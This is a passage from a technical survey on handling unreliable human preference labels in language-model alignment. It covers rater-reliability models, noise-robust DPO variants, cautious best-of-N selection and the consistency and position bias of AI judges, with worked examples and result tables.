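3. Work out the answers again, giving more weight to raters with better scores.
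4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results stop changing.

The guesses are probabilities, so items with doubtful answers have less effect on a rater's score. Each round makes the model fit the ratings at least as well as before, but the process can settle on a solution that isn't the best one.

If the two answers are equally likely to be better and a rater is right with probability p, the correct weight for that rater's vote is

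weight = log(p / (1 − p))

using the natural logarithm. A rater who is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.20, and one who is right 60% of the time has a weight of 0.41. Five raters of the weaker kind have a combined weight of 2.03, so the one strong rater outweighs all five. It is a narrow win, since the strong rater's choice has only a 54% chance of being right. A rater who guesses has a weight of zero. One who is right 30% of the time has a weight of −0.85, so the method counts that person's vote for the opposite answer.

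Dawid and Skene's method also allows for raters who lean towards a particular label. *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) gives an example in which 20% of items belong to category 1 and 80% to category 2. Two raters choose category 1 for an item and a third chooses category 2. But the first two often choose category 1 by mistake, and the third rarely misses an item that belongs to category 1. The method therefore gives category 2 a probability of 89%, against the majority. This is partly because category 2 is more common, but the probability would still be 66% if the two categories were equally common.

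The method assumes that raters err independently once the true answer is fixed. Passonneau and Carpenter note that this assumption can fail on hard items. When annotators marked names in a collection of texts, several missed the same difficult names.

### Comparisons and rankings

Dawid and Skene's method treats each item separately. A set of comparisons contains more information than that, because the same document or model can appear in many pairs. Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, used this in a method called Crowd-BT, which adds a reliability score η for each rater to the Bradley-Terry model:

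P(rater picks A) = η × σ(gap) + (1 − η) × σ(−gap)

Here σ is the Bradley-Terry curve. This is the earlier formula for randomly flipped labels, except that each rater has a separate flip rate of 1 − η.

Chen and colleagues tested Crowd-BT on 491 documents with known reading levels. They collected 12,728 comparisons from 624 online workers, who judged which of two passages was harder to read. Crowd-BT put 69.8% of document pairs in the right order, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. Taking a majority vote on each pair before fitting the model lowered this to 66.9%, probably because it makes a 3–2 split count as much as a unanimous vote.

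The improvement was small, perhaps because most workers were already good at the task. Each worker also made at most 40 comparisons. Even with an answer key, 40 comparisons would measure an accuracy of 80% only to within about 12 percentage points either way.

In simulations, Chen and colleagues also divided 4,000 ratings among different numbers of pairs. Crowd-BT ordered about 95% of items correctly with 4,000 pairs rated once each, 89% with 400 pairs rated ten times each and 80% with 200 pairs rated 20 times each. It can estimate raters' reliability even when each pair is rated only once, because the pairs overlap. If one rater says A beats B and others find that B beats C and C beats A, the first rating looks doubtful. Chatbot preference data often lacks this overlap, since each answer may appear in only one pair.

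Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons*, proposed a method called BBQ, which assumes that a rater follows the Bradley-Terry model with probability q and otherwise chooses at random. The worst rater this allows is one who always chooses at random, so BBQ never reverses anyone's vote. Much like Dawid and Skene's method, it alternates between estimating the raters' quality and the items' scores.

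The researchers collected comparisons of compressed images from raters who had passed a quality screen and raters who had not. They repeatedly resampled the data and counted how often each method picked the same best item as it did on the full dataset.

| Raters | Bradley-Terry | Crowd-BT | BBQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screened | 98.9% | 98.6% | 99.8% |
| Unscreened | 24.3% | 33.2% | 61.9% |
| Both groups | 75.1% | 85.3% | 99.3% |

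These figures measure how stable each method's choice is, not whether the choice is correct. The data also included a reference image that should have ranked first, and with unscreened raters only BBQ ranked it first. Screening the raters helped even more than using BBQ, since every method was stable with screened raters. On two datasets of chatbot comparisons, BBQ had almost no advantage over the Bradley-Terry model.

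Giving raters different weights may be better than excluding the worst ones, because the harm ratings that Ghafouri and colleagues studied showed no clear gap in consistency between good and bad raters.

### Using reliability in training

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) applied these ideas to preference training in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*. Their method, RGPO, runs Dawid and Skene's steps on pairs that several people have rated, with a tie as a third possible answer. It drops the pairs that are probably ties and trains on the rest, giving more weight to pairs on which reliable raters agree. The weighting is fairly mild. With the formula the researchers preferred, a 3–2 split between equally reliable raters counts 58% as much as a unanimous vote.

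The table shows how often each of two small language models, trained on the "helpfulness" ratings in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, gave better answers than an older GPT-4 model on the Arena-Hard test.

| Model and ratings | Before training | DPO | DPO with RGPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, MultiPref | 36.9% | 43.7% | 46.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MultiPref | 74.4% | 78.2% | 77.1% |
| Llama 3 8B, HelpSteer2 | 36.9% | 35.0% | 36.7% |
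| Qwen2.5 7B, HelpSteer2 | 74.4% | 74.8% | 76.9% |

Only the first improvement over DPO was statistically significant. On a second test, AlpacaEval 2 corrected for length, RGPO beat DPO in all four cases, by 1 to 3 points. Both tests use AI judges, so the study doesn't show whether people would notice a difference.

Some of the benefit may come from discarding disputed pairs. RGPO classed 29% of MultiPref pairs as ties, compared with 12% when every rater had equal weight. When the researchers instead removed the pairs on which raters felt least confident, Llama's Arena-Hard score rose to 45.2%, a gain about half as large as RGPO's.

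RGPO also requires knowing which ratings came from the same person. MultiPref includes identifiers for its 227 raters, but HelpSteer2 doesn't, so Huang and colleagues used each rating's position in the list as a substitute. If different people gave the first rating for different pairs, the resulting score doesn't describe any real rater. Other methods that adjust for individual raters, such as the one in *PEBS* (2026), also need stable identifiers. A developer could solve this with little effort by attaching an anonymous number to each rater's work.

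Rater identifiers don't help much if a rater has done very little. In MultiPref, some people received very low reliability scores mainly because they had rated only a few pairs. Reliability is also harder to estimate when raters have only two options. *REALM* (2026) describes a method that learns each rater's expertise while training a language model. For a reliable rater whose true score was 0.9, it estimated between 0.81 and 0.99 when there were more than two options, but only 0.28 on a task with two.

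### Raters who know some subjects better than others

A single reliability score can hide large differences in a rater's accuracy across subjects. Suppose a nurse is right on 90% of medical comparisons and 60% of programming ones. If the nurse judges equal numbers of each, the average accuracy is 75% and every vote has a weight of 1.10. With separate scores, the nurse's medical votes have a weight of 2.20 and the programming votes have a weight of 0.41.

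The drawback is that each score is based on less data. If a rater's 40 comparisons are split evenly across four subjects, each score depends on only ten, and the margin of error on an accuracy of 80% grows from 12 percentage points to 25. A common solution, called partial pooling, is to move each score towards the rater's overall average, and to move it further when there is less data. For example, if the nurse has judged ten medical pairs and got nine right, a developer could add 20 imaginary comparisons at the nurse's average accuracy of 75%. The estimate for medicine is then 24 out of 30, or 80%, and it rises if the nurse remains as accurate over more medical pairs.

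A developer can also use what it already knows about raters. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) grouped evaluators by whether they had expertise in both robotics and aerospace, only one, or neither, then modelled each group's preferences separately. Groups defined by background don't depend on who agrees with whom, which matters when most raters are wrong.

### When the majority is wrong

These methods estimate each rater's reliability largely from agreement with the other raters, so they can give the least weight to the person who knows most. Suppose four lay raters and a pharmacist compare answers to 100 questions about drugs. Everyone picks the right answer on 60 questions, but on the other 40 the wrong answer is more fluent, and all four lay raters choose it.

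Dawid and Skene's method begins with the majority's answers, 40 of which are wrong. It therefore estimates that the lay raters are right 100% of the time and the pharmacist 60%, when the reverse is true. The method then gives the lay raters even more weight. Repeating the steps changes nothing, because the method treats the same mistake made by four people as four independent pieces of evidence.

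Aczel and colleagues cite as evidence for the validity of BBQ's quality scores that they correlate with raters' agreement with the final ranking. The correlation was 0.72 among unscreened raters. But a method that gives higher scores to raters who agree with the others would produce such a correlation whether the majority was right or wrong.

Chen and colleagues ran simulations in which they varied the raters' average accuracy and measured the share of items that each method ordered correctly. In one version of Crowd-BT, they first scored each rater on five "gold" pairs with known answers.

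| Average rater accuracy | Bradley-Terry | Crowd-BT | Crowd-BT with five gold pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 83% | 89% | 92% | 92% |
| 67% | 80% | 87% | 87% |
| 50% | 54% | 85% | 85% |
| 33% | 17% | 11% | 90% |

When most raters were wrong, Crowd-BT did worse than a model that treated everyone equally, but five gold pairs were enough to correct it. But each simulated rater was equally accurate on every pair, so the gold pairs were a fair sample of their work. In the pharmacist example, every rater would correctly judge gold pairs drawn from the 60 easy questions. The developer would need to include questions where the wrong answer sounds better. If there were ten of these, the lay raters would fail them all and the pharmacist would pass.

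Chen and colleagues suggest that a developer without experts could treat a pair as gold if more than ten raters have judged it and at least 90% of them agree. This would catch people who guess, but it would also count a widely shared mistake as the correct answer.

### Keeping disagreement in the model

The same methods can exclude the judgements of raters whose values differ from the majority's. Suppose 70 raters prefer short answers, 30 prefer detailed ones, and the two groups choose differently on half of all pairs. The majority label always matches the larger group's choice, so the smaller group appears to be right 50% of the time and gets zero weight, as would raters who chose at random.

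A developer can tell these cases apart by checking whether the low-scoring raters agree with one another. People who guess agree about half the time, while the 30 who like detail would agree nearly always. The developer could then model the groups separately. *PrefMoE* (2026) does something similar with a reward model made of several specialised parts, tested on simulated robots. Its advantage over a single model was negligible with 10 raters but substantial with 100, even though the total number of comparisons stayed the same. A rival method that filtered out suspicious labels did notably worse as the number of raters grew, because many of the labels reflected real differences in preference.

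Giving every rater equal weight doesn't make the result neutral either. *Understanding Hidden Context in Preference Learning* proves that standard preference learning in effect uses a voting rule called the Borda count, which scores each answer by how often it beats the alternatives. Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40% B, C, A. A beats each alternative 60% of the time. B beats A 40% of the time and C every time, an average of 70%, so B gets the highest score although most raters prefer A. If the developer had left out C, A would have won.

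*Preference Learning in Alignment* points out that this also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. In the example, the 60% could make A win by pretending to prefer C to B.

Choosing one winner can also hide how much support the other answers have. In the Malaysian study by Chua and colleagues, each prompt had three answers. The first won on 57 prompts, the second on 36 and the third on 14. But the first was acceptable to most judges on 79 prompts, the second on 80 and the third on 73, so the third was nearly as widely acceptable as the others.

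*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proposes a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. A wide range can reveal "hidden context", something that affected the ratings but is missing from the data, such as who the rater was or which instructions they followed.

Suppose half the raters judge helpfulness and half judge safety. Detailed instructions for a dangerous task score 5 with the first group and −3 with the second, while a cautious answer scores 0.5 with both. The dangerous instructions have the higher average, 1 against 0.5. A developer who can see the whole range of scores could instead choose the cautious answer because its lowest score is higher. In experiments with chatbots, Siththaranjan and colleagues found that their approach made models significantly less vulnerable to jailbreaks,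 which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

Judging answers by their lowest scores lets a small group of raters, or a few careless ones, veto an answer that everyone else likes. The range of scores can also be hard to estimate. A 50–50 split on one pair looks the same whether every rater is guessing or two groups firmly disagree, so the model has to infer the difference from other comparisons. *Distributional Preference Learning* does not settle when the model can do this accurately.

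## Training and selection methods that tolerate wrong labels

Many preference datasets have only one label per pair and no record of who gave it, which rules out most ways of combining raters' judgements. Developers can still change the training so that wrong labels do less damage, or choose more carefully among the model's outputs afterwards.

### Correcting the loss

DPO penalises a language model for favouring the answer that the rater rejected. Call this penalty L(recorded order), and call the penalty under the opposite label L(reversed order). Conservative DPO (cDPO) mixes the two:

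cDPO loss = (1 − ε) × L(recorded order) + ε × L(reversed order)

where ε is the share of labels that the developer thinks are flipped. This is a form of label smoothing. With ε = 0.1, the model learns that the recorded winner should win 90% of the time, not always, so it stops widening the gap at about 2.2 points. Smoothing prevents overconfidence in any single label, but it doesn't undo the flips. Random flips have already pulled the win rates in the data towards 50%, and smoothing pulls them further.

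Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, subtract the second term instead:

robust DPO loss = [(1 − ε) × L(recorded order) − ε × L(reversed order)] / (1 − 2ε)

An example with 100 copies of one pair, 20 of them with flipped labels, and ε set to 0.2 shows why this works. The 80 correct labels add 80 × 0.8 = 64 units of the correct penalty, and the 20 flipped ones subtract 20 × 0.2 = 4, which leaves 60. The flipped labels also add 20 × 0.8 = 16 units of the wrong penalty, but the correct ones subtract 80 × 0.2 = 16, which leaves none. Dividing 60 by 1 − 2ε = 0.6 gives 100 units of the correct penalty, the same total as with no flipped labels.

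The correction depends on a good estimate of ε. The table shows the gap a model would learn from unlimited data when the true gap is 2 points and 20% of labels are flipped.

| Loss | Learned gap |
|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0.99 |
| cDPO, ε = 0.2 | 0.56 |
| Robust DPO, ε = 0.1 | 1.30 |
| Robust DPO, ε = 0.2 | 2.00 |
| Robust DPO, ε = 0.25 | 3.10 |
| Robust DPO, ε = 0.3 | Grows without limit |

A guess that is too low corrects only part of the damage, while one that is too high exaggerates the gap. If the guess is above about 27%, the model can always reduce its loss by widening the gap further.

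As ε nears one half, the divisor 1 − 2ε nears zero and each label has a larger effect. At ε = 0.4, the recorded order has a weight of 3 and the reversed order a weight of −2. At ε = 0.45, the weights are 5.5 and −4.5. The effects of flipped labels still cancel on average, but a few of them can change the result substantially. Chowdhury and colleagues' bound on the data needed grows as 1/(1 − 2ε)², the same factor as for telling two close answers apart.

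Robust DPO also pushes the model harder towards every recorded winner, including the wrong ones. It adds a constant ε/(1 − 2ε) to the push from every pair, even when the model already agrees with the rater, and relies on correct labels outnumbering flipped ones among similar pairs.

Chowdhury and colleagues tested the method by having GPT-2 large, a small older model, complete film reviews as positively as possible. A sentiment classifier's score, from 0 to 1, served as the measure of each review's true quality. With 40% of the labels flipped at random, robust DPO averaged 0.99, the same as DPO with clean labels. Ordinary DPO averaged 0.88, and cDPO, which uses label smoothing, averaged 0.83. When the researchers trained a separate reward model, smoothing outperformed the ordinary loss, with 0.87 compared with 0.78, but the robust loss reached 0.94.

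The researchers also trained Llama 2 7B on the human choices in HH-RLHF, with ε set to 0.1. Compared with the starting model, robust DPO improved the win rate against the dataset's chosen answers by 51%, DPO by 46% and cDPO by 39%. The advantage is smaller than in the film review test, but it is better evidence for practical use.

### Finding doubtful pairs

Using a single ε assumes that an obvious pair and a close one are equally likely to have the wrong label. The simplest alternative is confidence filtering, where a developer trains a model on all the pairs, drops those for which the model confidently predicts the opposite label, and trains again. *ROPO* (2024) combines repeated filtering with a loss designed for noisy labels.

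In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability that each pair of answers has a flipped label. Their method, FA-DPO, uses a simple statistical model to estimate this from the answers' lengths, the probability the language model assigns to their wording, and how far training has raised or lowered the probability of each answer. Training alternates between updating the statistical model and updating the language model.

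Suppose a pair has a flip probability of 20% and the language model gives the recorded winner a 10% chance of being better. Ordinary DPO would push the model towards the recorded winner with a strength of 0.9, and FA-DPO with a strength of 0.21. At a flip probability of 50%, FA-DPO pushes the model in neither direction, and above 50% it trains the model towards the recorded loser.

The table shows results for Pythia-1B, a small language model trained on UltraFeedback. Accuracy is the share of test pairs that the model ranks correctly, and the win rate is how often another AI judges its answers better than those it gave before preference training.

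| Labels flipped | Accuracy, DPO | Accuracy, FA-DPO | Win rate, DPO | Win rate, FA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68% | 73% | 67% | 67% |
| 20% | 59% | 70% | 56% | 67% |
| 40% | 52% | 71% | 64% | 70% |

FA-DPO was much better at ranking pairs after labels were flipped, but its advantage in writing answers was less consistent, and it had no advantage with the original labels. The test also favoured FA-DPO because Xu and colleagues chose which labels to flip with the same type of formula that FA-DPO fits, although they let the method use only the length information.

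FA-DPO has another weakness when raters share a bias. If raters favour long answers, a label is more likely to be wrong when the longer answer won. FA-DPO's formula uses the size of the length difference but not which answer is longer, so it gives the same flip probability whichever answer won.

Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, add a third possibility, that neither answer is clearly better. Their method, posterior label correction, starts with ordinary DPO. It then measures how strongly the model being trained favours each recorded winner and compares this margin with a running average. A margin well above average suggests that the label is right, one well below suggests that it is flipped, and one near the average suggests a tie. Based on this comparison, the method blends the ordinary loss, the reversed loss and a loss that shrinks the margin.

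This rule can treat a pair as flipped even when the model agrees with the label. If the average margin is 2 and the spread is 1, a pair with a margin of 0.5 is well below average, although the model still prefers the recorded winner. In one test, Cho and colleagues flipped only 5% of labels, but the method gave 27% of its total weight to the "flipped" option. Some of the original labels were probably wrong too, but likely too few to explain the difference. When the researchers flipped 20% of labels, a flipped pair got a higher "flipped" weight than an unflipped one about 73% of the time.

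Models trained with PLC-DPO nevertheless won an average of 60.5% of comparisons with models trained with ordinary DPO, across 57 combinations of dataset, model and test. The next-best method averaged 55.5%. In its worst combination, PLC-DPO won 41.2%. A reward model judged most of these comparisons, though Claude Sonnet 4.6 also preferred PLC-DPO in a smaller check.

With 30% of labels flipped, PLC-DPO won 62% of comparisons with a model trained by DPO on unflipped labels, while ROPO won 57%. But the Vicuna test used for these comparisons has only 80 questions, so the margin of error is about 11 percentage points. PLC-DPO's win rate was also higher with 20% of labels flipped than with 5%, probably by chance.

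SelectiveRM, an optimal-transport method that Pan and colleagues published in May 2026, works on scores for single answers rather than pairs. It matches rated answers with the reward model's predictions, using a penalty that rises with differences in meaning and in score. A label that contradicts the scores of similar answers gets a high penalty. The developer sets the share of labels to match, such as 80%, and the labels with the highest penalties stay unmatched and do not affect training.

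On HelpSteer data with flipped labels, SelectiveRM cut the reward model's mean squared error from 0.083 to 0.063, slightly better than the best rival's 0.066. The benefit was smaller after preference training, with one language model's safety score rising from 0.727 to 0.745. The best quota was roughly the share of correct labels, so a developer again needs to know how noisy the dataset is. Automatic estimates of that noise are unreliable.

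### How the methods rank

In *CompassDPO*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared six methods on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of safety judgements. They flipped up to 30% of the training labels at random, trained Pythia-2.8B and tested it on held-out prompts. Their method, CompassDPO, partly reverses the loss on a few pairs where the model most strongly favours the response labelled worse. It also limits the influence of the pairs with the largest losses. The comparison included IPO, which replaces DPO's loss with a squared error, and Dr.DPO, which is designed to be less sensitive to outlying pairs.

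| Method | Win rate, 0% flipped | 10% | 20% | 30% | Unsafe answers, 0% flipped | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 44.2% | 45.1% | 43.2% | 41.8% | 57.1% | 69.1% |
| IPO | 45.3% | 43.6% | 43.4% | 42.2% | 61.7% | 68.8% |
| cDPO | 45.3% | 44.4% | 43.9% | 42.7% | 60.3% | 71.3% |
| Robust DPO | 46.5% | 46.3% | 44.1% | 43.0% | 57.8% | 65.7% |
| Dr.DPO | 57.4% | 56.6% | 54.8% | 52.9% | 17.0% | 32.0% |
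| CompassDPO | 59.9% | 58.2% | 56.5% | 55.1% | 13.0% | 22.1% |

CompassDPO came first and Dr.DPO second at every flip rate, well ahead of the rest. But CompassDPO already led DPO by 15.7 points with no labels flipped. The lead shrank to 13.3 points with 30% flipped, because CompassDPO's win rate fell by 4.8 points and DPO's by 2.4.

Liu and colleagues describe DPO as highly sensitive to flipped labels, but these win rates don't support that. DPO's win rate had little room to fall, since it began only 4 points above that of the model before any fine-tuning. The share of unsafe answers better supports their description, rising by 12 points for DPO and 9 for CompassDPO. The table is evidence that CompassDPO trains this model better for safety, but it is weaker evidence that CompassDPO tolerates wrong labels better.

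The ranking also depends on the model. With Llama 3 8B and no added flips, robust DPO's win rate of 82.1% nearly matched Dr.DPO's 82.5%, while DPO reached 69.2% and cDPO 59.5%.

The ranking of methods also changes between studies. Across the 57 combinations that Cho and colleagues tested, Dr.DPO won 50.3% of comparisons with ordinary DPO and RE-PO won 49.2%, so neither was a real improvement. RE-PO estimates how likely each label is to be right and weights the two possible orders accordingly. ROPO won 59.6% when trained on the original UltraFeedback labels, but 46.7% across all the combinations. In both studies, the top method was the researchers' own. A developer should therefore treat a published ranking as a list of methods to try, and compare them with ordinary DPO on its own data.

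### Choosing outputs cautiously

Developers can also accept that some of the reward model's scores will be wrong and limit how much they rely on them. *Robust Preference Optimization* (2024) does this in training by considering a range of reward models that fit the comparisons reasonably well. It trains the language model to improve as much as possible according to whichever of those reward models shows the least improvement. If only some of them favour long answers, making answers longer is unlikely to improve this worst-case result.

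Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, studied the same problem for choosing among finished outputs. They proved that no selection method can guarantee a loss of quality, compared with the target, smaller than

¼ × √(C × E)

E is the reward model's mean squared error on the answers the language model typically writes. C measures how rarely the language model writes the target answers. If only one answer is good and the model writes it once in 100 attempts, C is 100.

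An example shows where the formula comes from. Suppose quality runs from 0 to 1, and the reward model is right about every answer except the good one, which it underrates by 0.4. That answer makes up 1% of the total, so E is 0.01 × 0.4² = 0.0016. This looks excellent, but the error affects the only answer that matters, and the formula gives an unavoidable loss of ¼ × √(100 × 0.0016) = 0.1. If the good answer is four times rarer and E stays the same, the loss doubles to 0.2.

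This is a worst-case result, so results on a particular task may be better. But generating more candidates can't remove the limit. The developer needs a more accurate reward model or a language model that writes good answers more often.

Best-of-N selection can do worse than this limit if N is too large. Suppose 10% of answers are good, and one in 1,000 is bad but has a feature that gives it the highest score. A small set of candidates may not include a good answer, but a large set will probably include one of the misleading answers, which will then be selected.

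| Candidates | Chance of keeping a good answer |
|---|---|
| 4 | 34% |
| 16 | 80% |
| 64 | 94% |
| 256 | 77% |
| 1,000 | 37% |

Huang and colleagues proved that best-of-N selection gets worse beyond some N, and that even the best choice of N matches their limit only under strict conditions. Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, favours high scores but penalises returning an answer much more often than the language model would write it. It goes through the candidates and accepts each with a probability that depends on its score, rather than always taking the top one. If the penalty allows an answer to be returned at most 20 times as often as the model would write it, the misleading answers in the example can be selected at most 2% of the time, however many candidates there are.

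In a test on school mathematics problems, accuracy under best-of-N selection rose and then fell as N grew, while accuracy under the pessimistic method levelled off. The drawback is that the same 2% limit applies to an excellent answer the model writes once in 1,000 attempts.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, consider that method too conservative because it penalises all unusual answers equally, whether or not the reward model is likely to be wrong about them. Their method, called caution, lowers individual scores:

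cautious score = reward model's score − λ × prediction error

The prediction error comes from a second, smaller network. This network learns to predict the reward model's internal representation of ordinary answers to practice questions, and tends to predict badly when an answer is unlike the ones it learned from. The parameter λ sets the size of the penalty. The method needs no extra human ratings.

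They generated up to 512 answers per question with Llama 3.2 3B and trained the predictor only on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. The table shows accuracy with 512 answers per question.

| Test | Reward model alone | Reward model with caution | Prediction error alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500, harder mathematics | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard, mixed reasoning | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

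Caution helped on all three tests. But on the two that the predictor had not been trained on, ignoring the reward model and choosing the answer with the smallest prediction error worked better than caution. Much of the benefit therefore came from avoiding a reward model that was making the choices worse. A developer testing caution would do well to include this simple comparison.

A simpler option is to choose among the candidates at random, favouring those with higher scores. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, analyse a version called soft best-of-N selection, which draws one of the N candidates with probability proportional to exp(β × score). A very large β gives ordinary best-of-N selection, and β = 0 gives every candidate an equal chance. If two candidates score 2.0 and 1.5 and β is 2, the first is about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen.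 Aminian and colleagues found that this method reduces overoptimisation, especially when the reward model is poor. With an accurate reward model, it lowers quality somewhat because it sometimes chooses a worse answer.

### Computer-made flips and human errors

Most of the evidence for the training methods comes from labels that researchers flipped by computer. People make more of their mistakes on close pairs, but the tests often left those pairs out. Chowdhury and colleagues removed pairs with a small quality gap from the film review data before flipping any labels, and Xu and colleagues did the same with UltraFeedback. A flip on a clear pair is easier for a model to detect, and in Wu's experiment it did far less damage than one on a close pair. These methods may therefore look more useful in the tests than they would be on human data.

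Few of the tests measured how well a method handles raters' own errors. The HH-RLHF test of robust DPO did, because it used people's choices as recorded. The CompassDPO results without added flips are partly relevant, because both people and AI labelled PKU-SafeRLHF. The unaltered UltraFeedback labels used to test FA-DPO came from an AI. Pan and colleagues used human scores from HelpSteer, but measured how well SelectiveRM handled the flips they had added.

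Cho and colleagues compared PLC-DPO's "tie" weights with disagreement among the human raters in MultiPref. The average weight was 0.081 for pairs on which raters were unanimous, 0.090 where they disagreed and 0.100 where most called a tie. These averages are in the right order, but they differ so little that one could infer little about any single pair from its weight.

The selection studies did not flip labels artificially, because their reward models already made mistakes. But the studies mostly used questions with checkable answers, where developers need human ratings less.

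Shared error is harder for all of these methods to handle. In the earlier example, raters' taste for length makes the worse answer look 0.3 points better. If the developer assumes that 20% of labels are random flips, robust DPO widens the worse answer's lead to 0.51 points. Methods that relabel pairs can do more harm, because they may reverse the labels of raters who correctly chose the shorter answer.

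Pan and colleagues acknowledge that SelectiveRM may struggle when errors resemble the patterns in correct labels. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that PLC-DPO's margins may be misleading when the model and its starting version share systematic errors. Caution has a similar weakness, because a fluent wrong answer may look ordinary and receive almost no penalty.

A more informative test would be to train models on lay raters' choices and compare the results with the judgements of experts who had time to check the answers. Even a few hundred expert-checked pairs of answers would let a developer see whether the labels a method reverses were wrong, and whether it mostly reverses labels from the more knowledgeable raters.

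## Replacing or supplementing raters with AI judges

An AI judge is a language model that compares or scores answers in place of a human rater. For a comparison, the developer gives it a prompt, two answers and instructions for choosing the better one. It is faster and cheaper than a person, and its verdicts are more consistent when repeated. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, had 16 judges compare the same chatbot answers several times. The judges' average consistency was 0.943, where 1 means identical verdicts every time. The people in the memory study repeated 68% of their choices after three days.

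Part of this consistency arises because Norman and colleagues turned off the randomness in how language models normally choose some of their words. Earlier studies that they cite found that judges repeated more than 95% of verdicts with it off, but sometimes only 70% with it on. Turning it off works much like taking a majority vote among many attempts by the same judge. It removes random error but keeps any mistake the judge tends to make.

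### When the trade pays

If k ratings of an answer share one error and also contain independent random errors, the expected squared error of their average is

(spread of shared error)² + (spread of random error)² / k

Suppose the shared error has a spread of 0.3 for human raters and 0.7 for an AI judge, and the random error has a spread of 1 for the raters and 0.1 for the judge.

| Ratings per answer | Squared error, people | Squared error, AI judge |
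|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.09 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 0.19 | 0.49 |

The AI judge is more accurate than two human raters combined but less accurate than three. Asking it ten times barely improves its accuracy because it makes the same mistakes each time.

An AI judge is a safer replacement for human raters when a decision depends on a few ratings of each answer than when its verdicts will train a model. With enough comparisons in the training data, people's random errors mostly cancel and the shared error remains, which in this example is much larger for the AI judge.

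### Predicting what a group thinks

*From Fallback to Frontline* (Amin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar formula to compare how well people and AI models predict a group's average opinion. At least 50 women, 50 men and 50 non-binary people had said whether they personally found each of 120 online comments toxic. Other people and several AI models then estimated what share of each group would say yes.

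For all three groups, one estimate from a GPT model was more accurate than one person's estimate. For women's opinions, it was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's answers. Matching that average doesn't require much accuracy, because each woman could only answer yes or no. If 60% of women find a comment toxic, an average of four answers is typically off by about 24 percentage points.

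The models were worse at predicting a group's toxicity judgments when the group was more specific, and generally worse when it was less common. People were better than most models at predicting which comments men and non-binary people would judge differently. Letting a model reason before answering could increase its error, apparently because it began to apply its own definition of toxicity instead of predicting what people would say.

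The study measured accuracy against the group's opinion. That is the right standard for questions about how people feel, but not for questions about drug doses, where a model that perfectly predicted lay raters would also predict their preference for a fluent wrong answer.

### The alternative annotator test

A developer who wants to replace raters needs some way to decide whether a particular model is good enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed one that needs at least three raters and typically 50 to 100 items:

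1. Have the people and the AI judge the same items.
2. Set one person aside. For each item, check whether the AI or that person agrees better with the remaining raters, and count a tie in favour of both.
3. Test whether the AI's score is significantly higher than the person's score minus an allowance, which reflects the AI's lower cost.
4. Repeat this for every person. The AI passes if it beats at least half of them.

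The researchers recommend an allowance of 10 percentage points for crowdworkers, 15 for skilled raters and 20 for experts, so the standard is loosest where the raters are most skilled. Suppose the AI agrees better with the other raters on 15 of 100 items, an expert does so on 20, and they tie on 65. Counting ties for both, the AI scores 80% and the expert 85%. The AI beats the expert with a 20-point allowance, but the same scores would not be enough with the 10-point allowance for crowdworkers. A pass therefore means that the AI is good enough for its price.

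Calderon and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on ten datasets. On nine of them, at least one model passed with at least one version of the instructions. No model passed on MT-Bench, where experts compare two chatbot conversations, the task closest to ordinary preference rating. But MT-Bench had only about two raters per item, so setting one aside left only one person's ratings to compare against. The models may have failed partly because there was too little data.

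Results also varied within a dataset. On photographs of skin lesions, every model tested passed on questions about colour but did poorly on those about shape. So a judge that passes on clarity may still fail on accuracy.

A more basic limit of the test, which Calderon and colleagues prove, is that a judge gets a perfect score by always predicting the raters' majority choice. In the earlier example of four lay raters and a pharmacist, such a judge would get 40 of the 100 drug questions wrong and still pass.

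*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) adapts the test for datasets in which different people rate different items. It repeatedly draws three human ratings per item, replaces one with the AI's, and measures how much agreement changes. The AI passes if the test shows that disagreement rises by less than 10%. About 100 items are often enough.

They tested 18 models on 20 datasets, though not every model on every dataset. With the default instructions, models passed in 71 of 201 cases (35%). When each model could use whichever instructions worked best, models passed in 95 (47%). The second figure is probably somewhat inflated by the winner's curse, because each model had several attempts on the same items.

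The test worked well on one dataset of images with known labels. Eight of the nine combinations of model and instructions that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. But people labelled those images with 94% accuracy, so their agreement was a good indication of the correct label. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that a bias shared by people and the AI limits every test of this kind. They also advise against using their test when human agreement is very low, because even an AI that answers at random can then pass. Human agreement was below the recommended level in most of their datasets of preferences between AI outputs.

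### Order and length

A judge can be highly consistent and still strongly prefer one position. In the study by Norman and colleagues, Qwen 3 8B had a consistency of 0.992, among the highest, but it chose one position about 69% of the time, even though each pair appeared in both orders. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a consistency of 0.988 and chose one position about 63% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 had almost no position bias.

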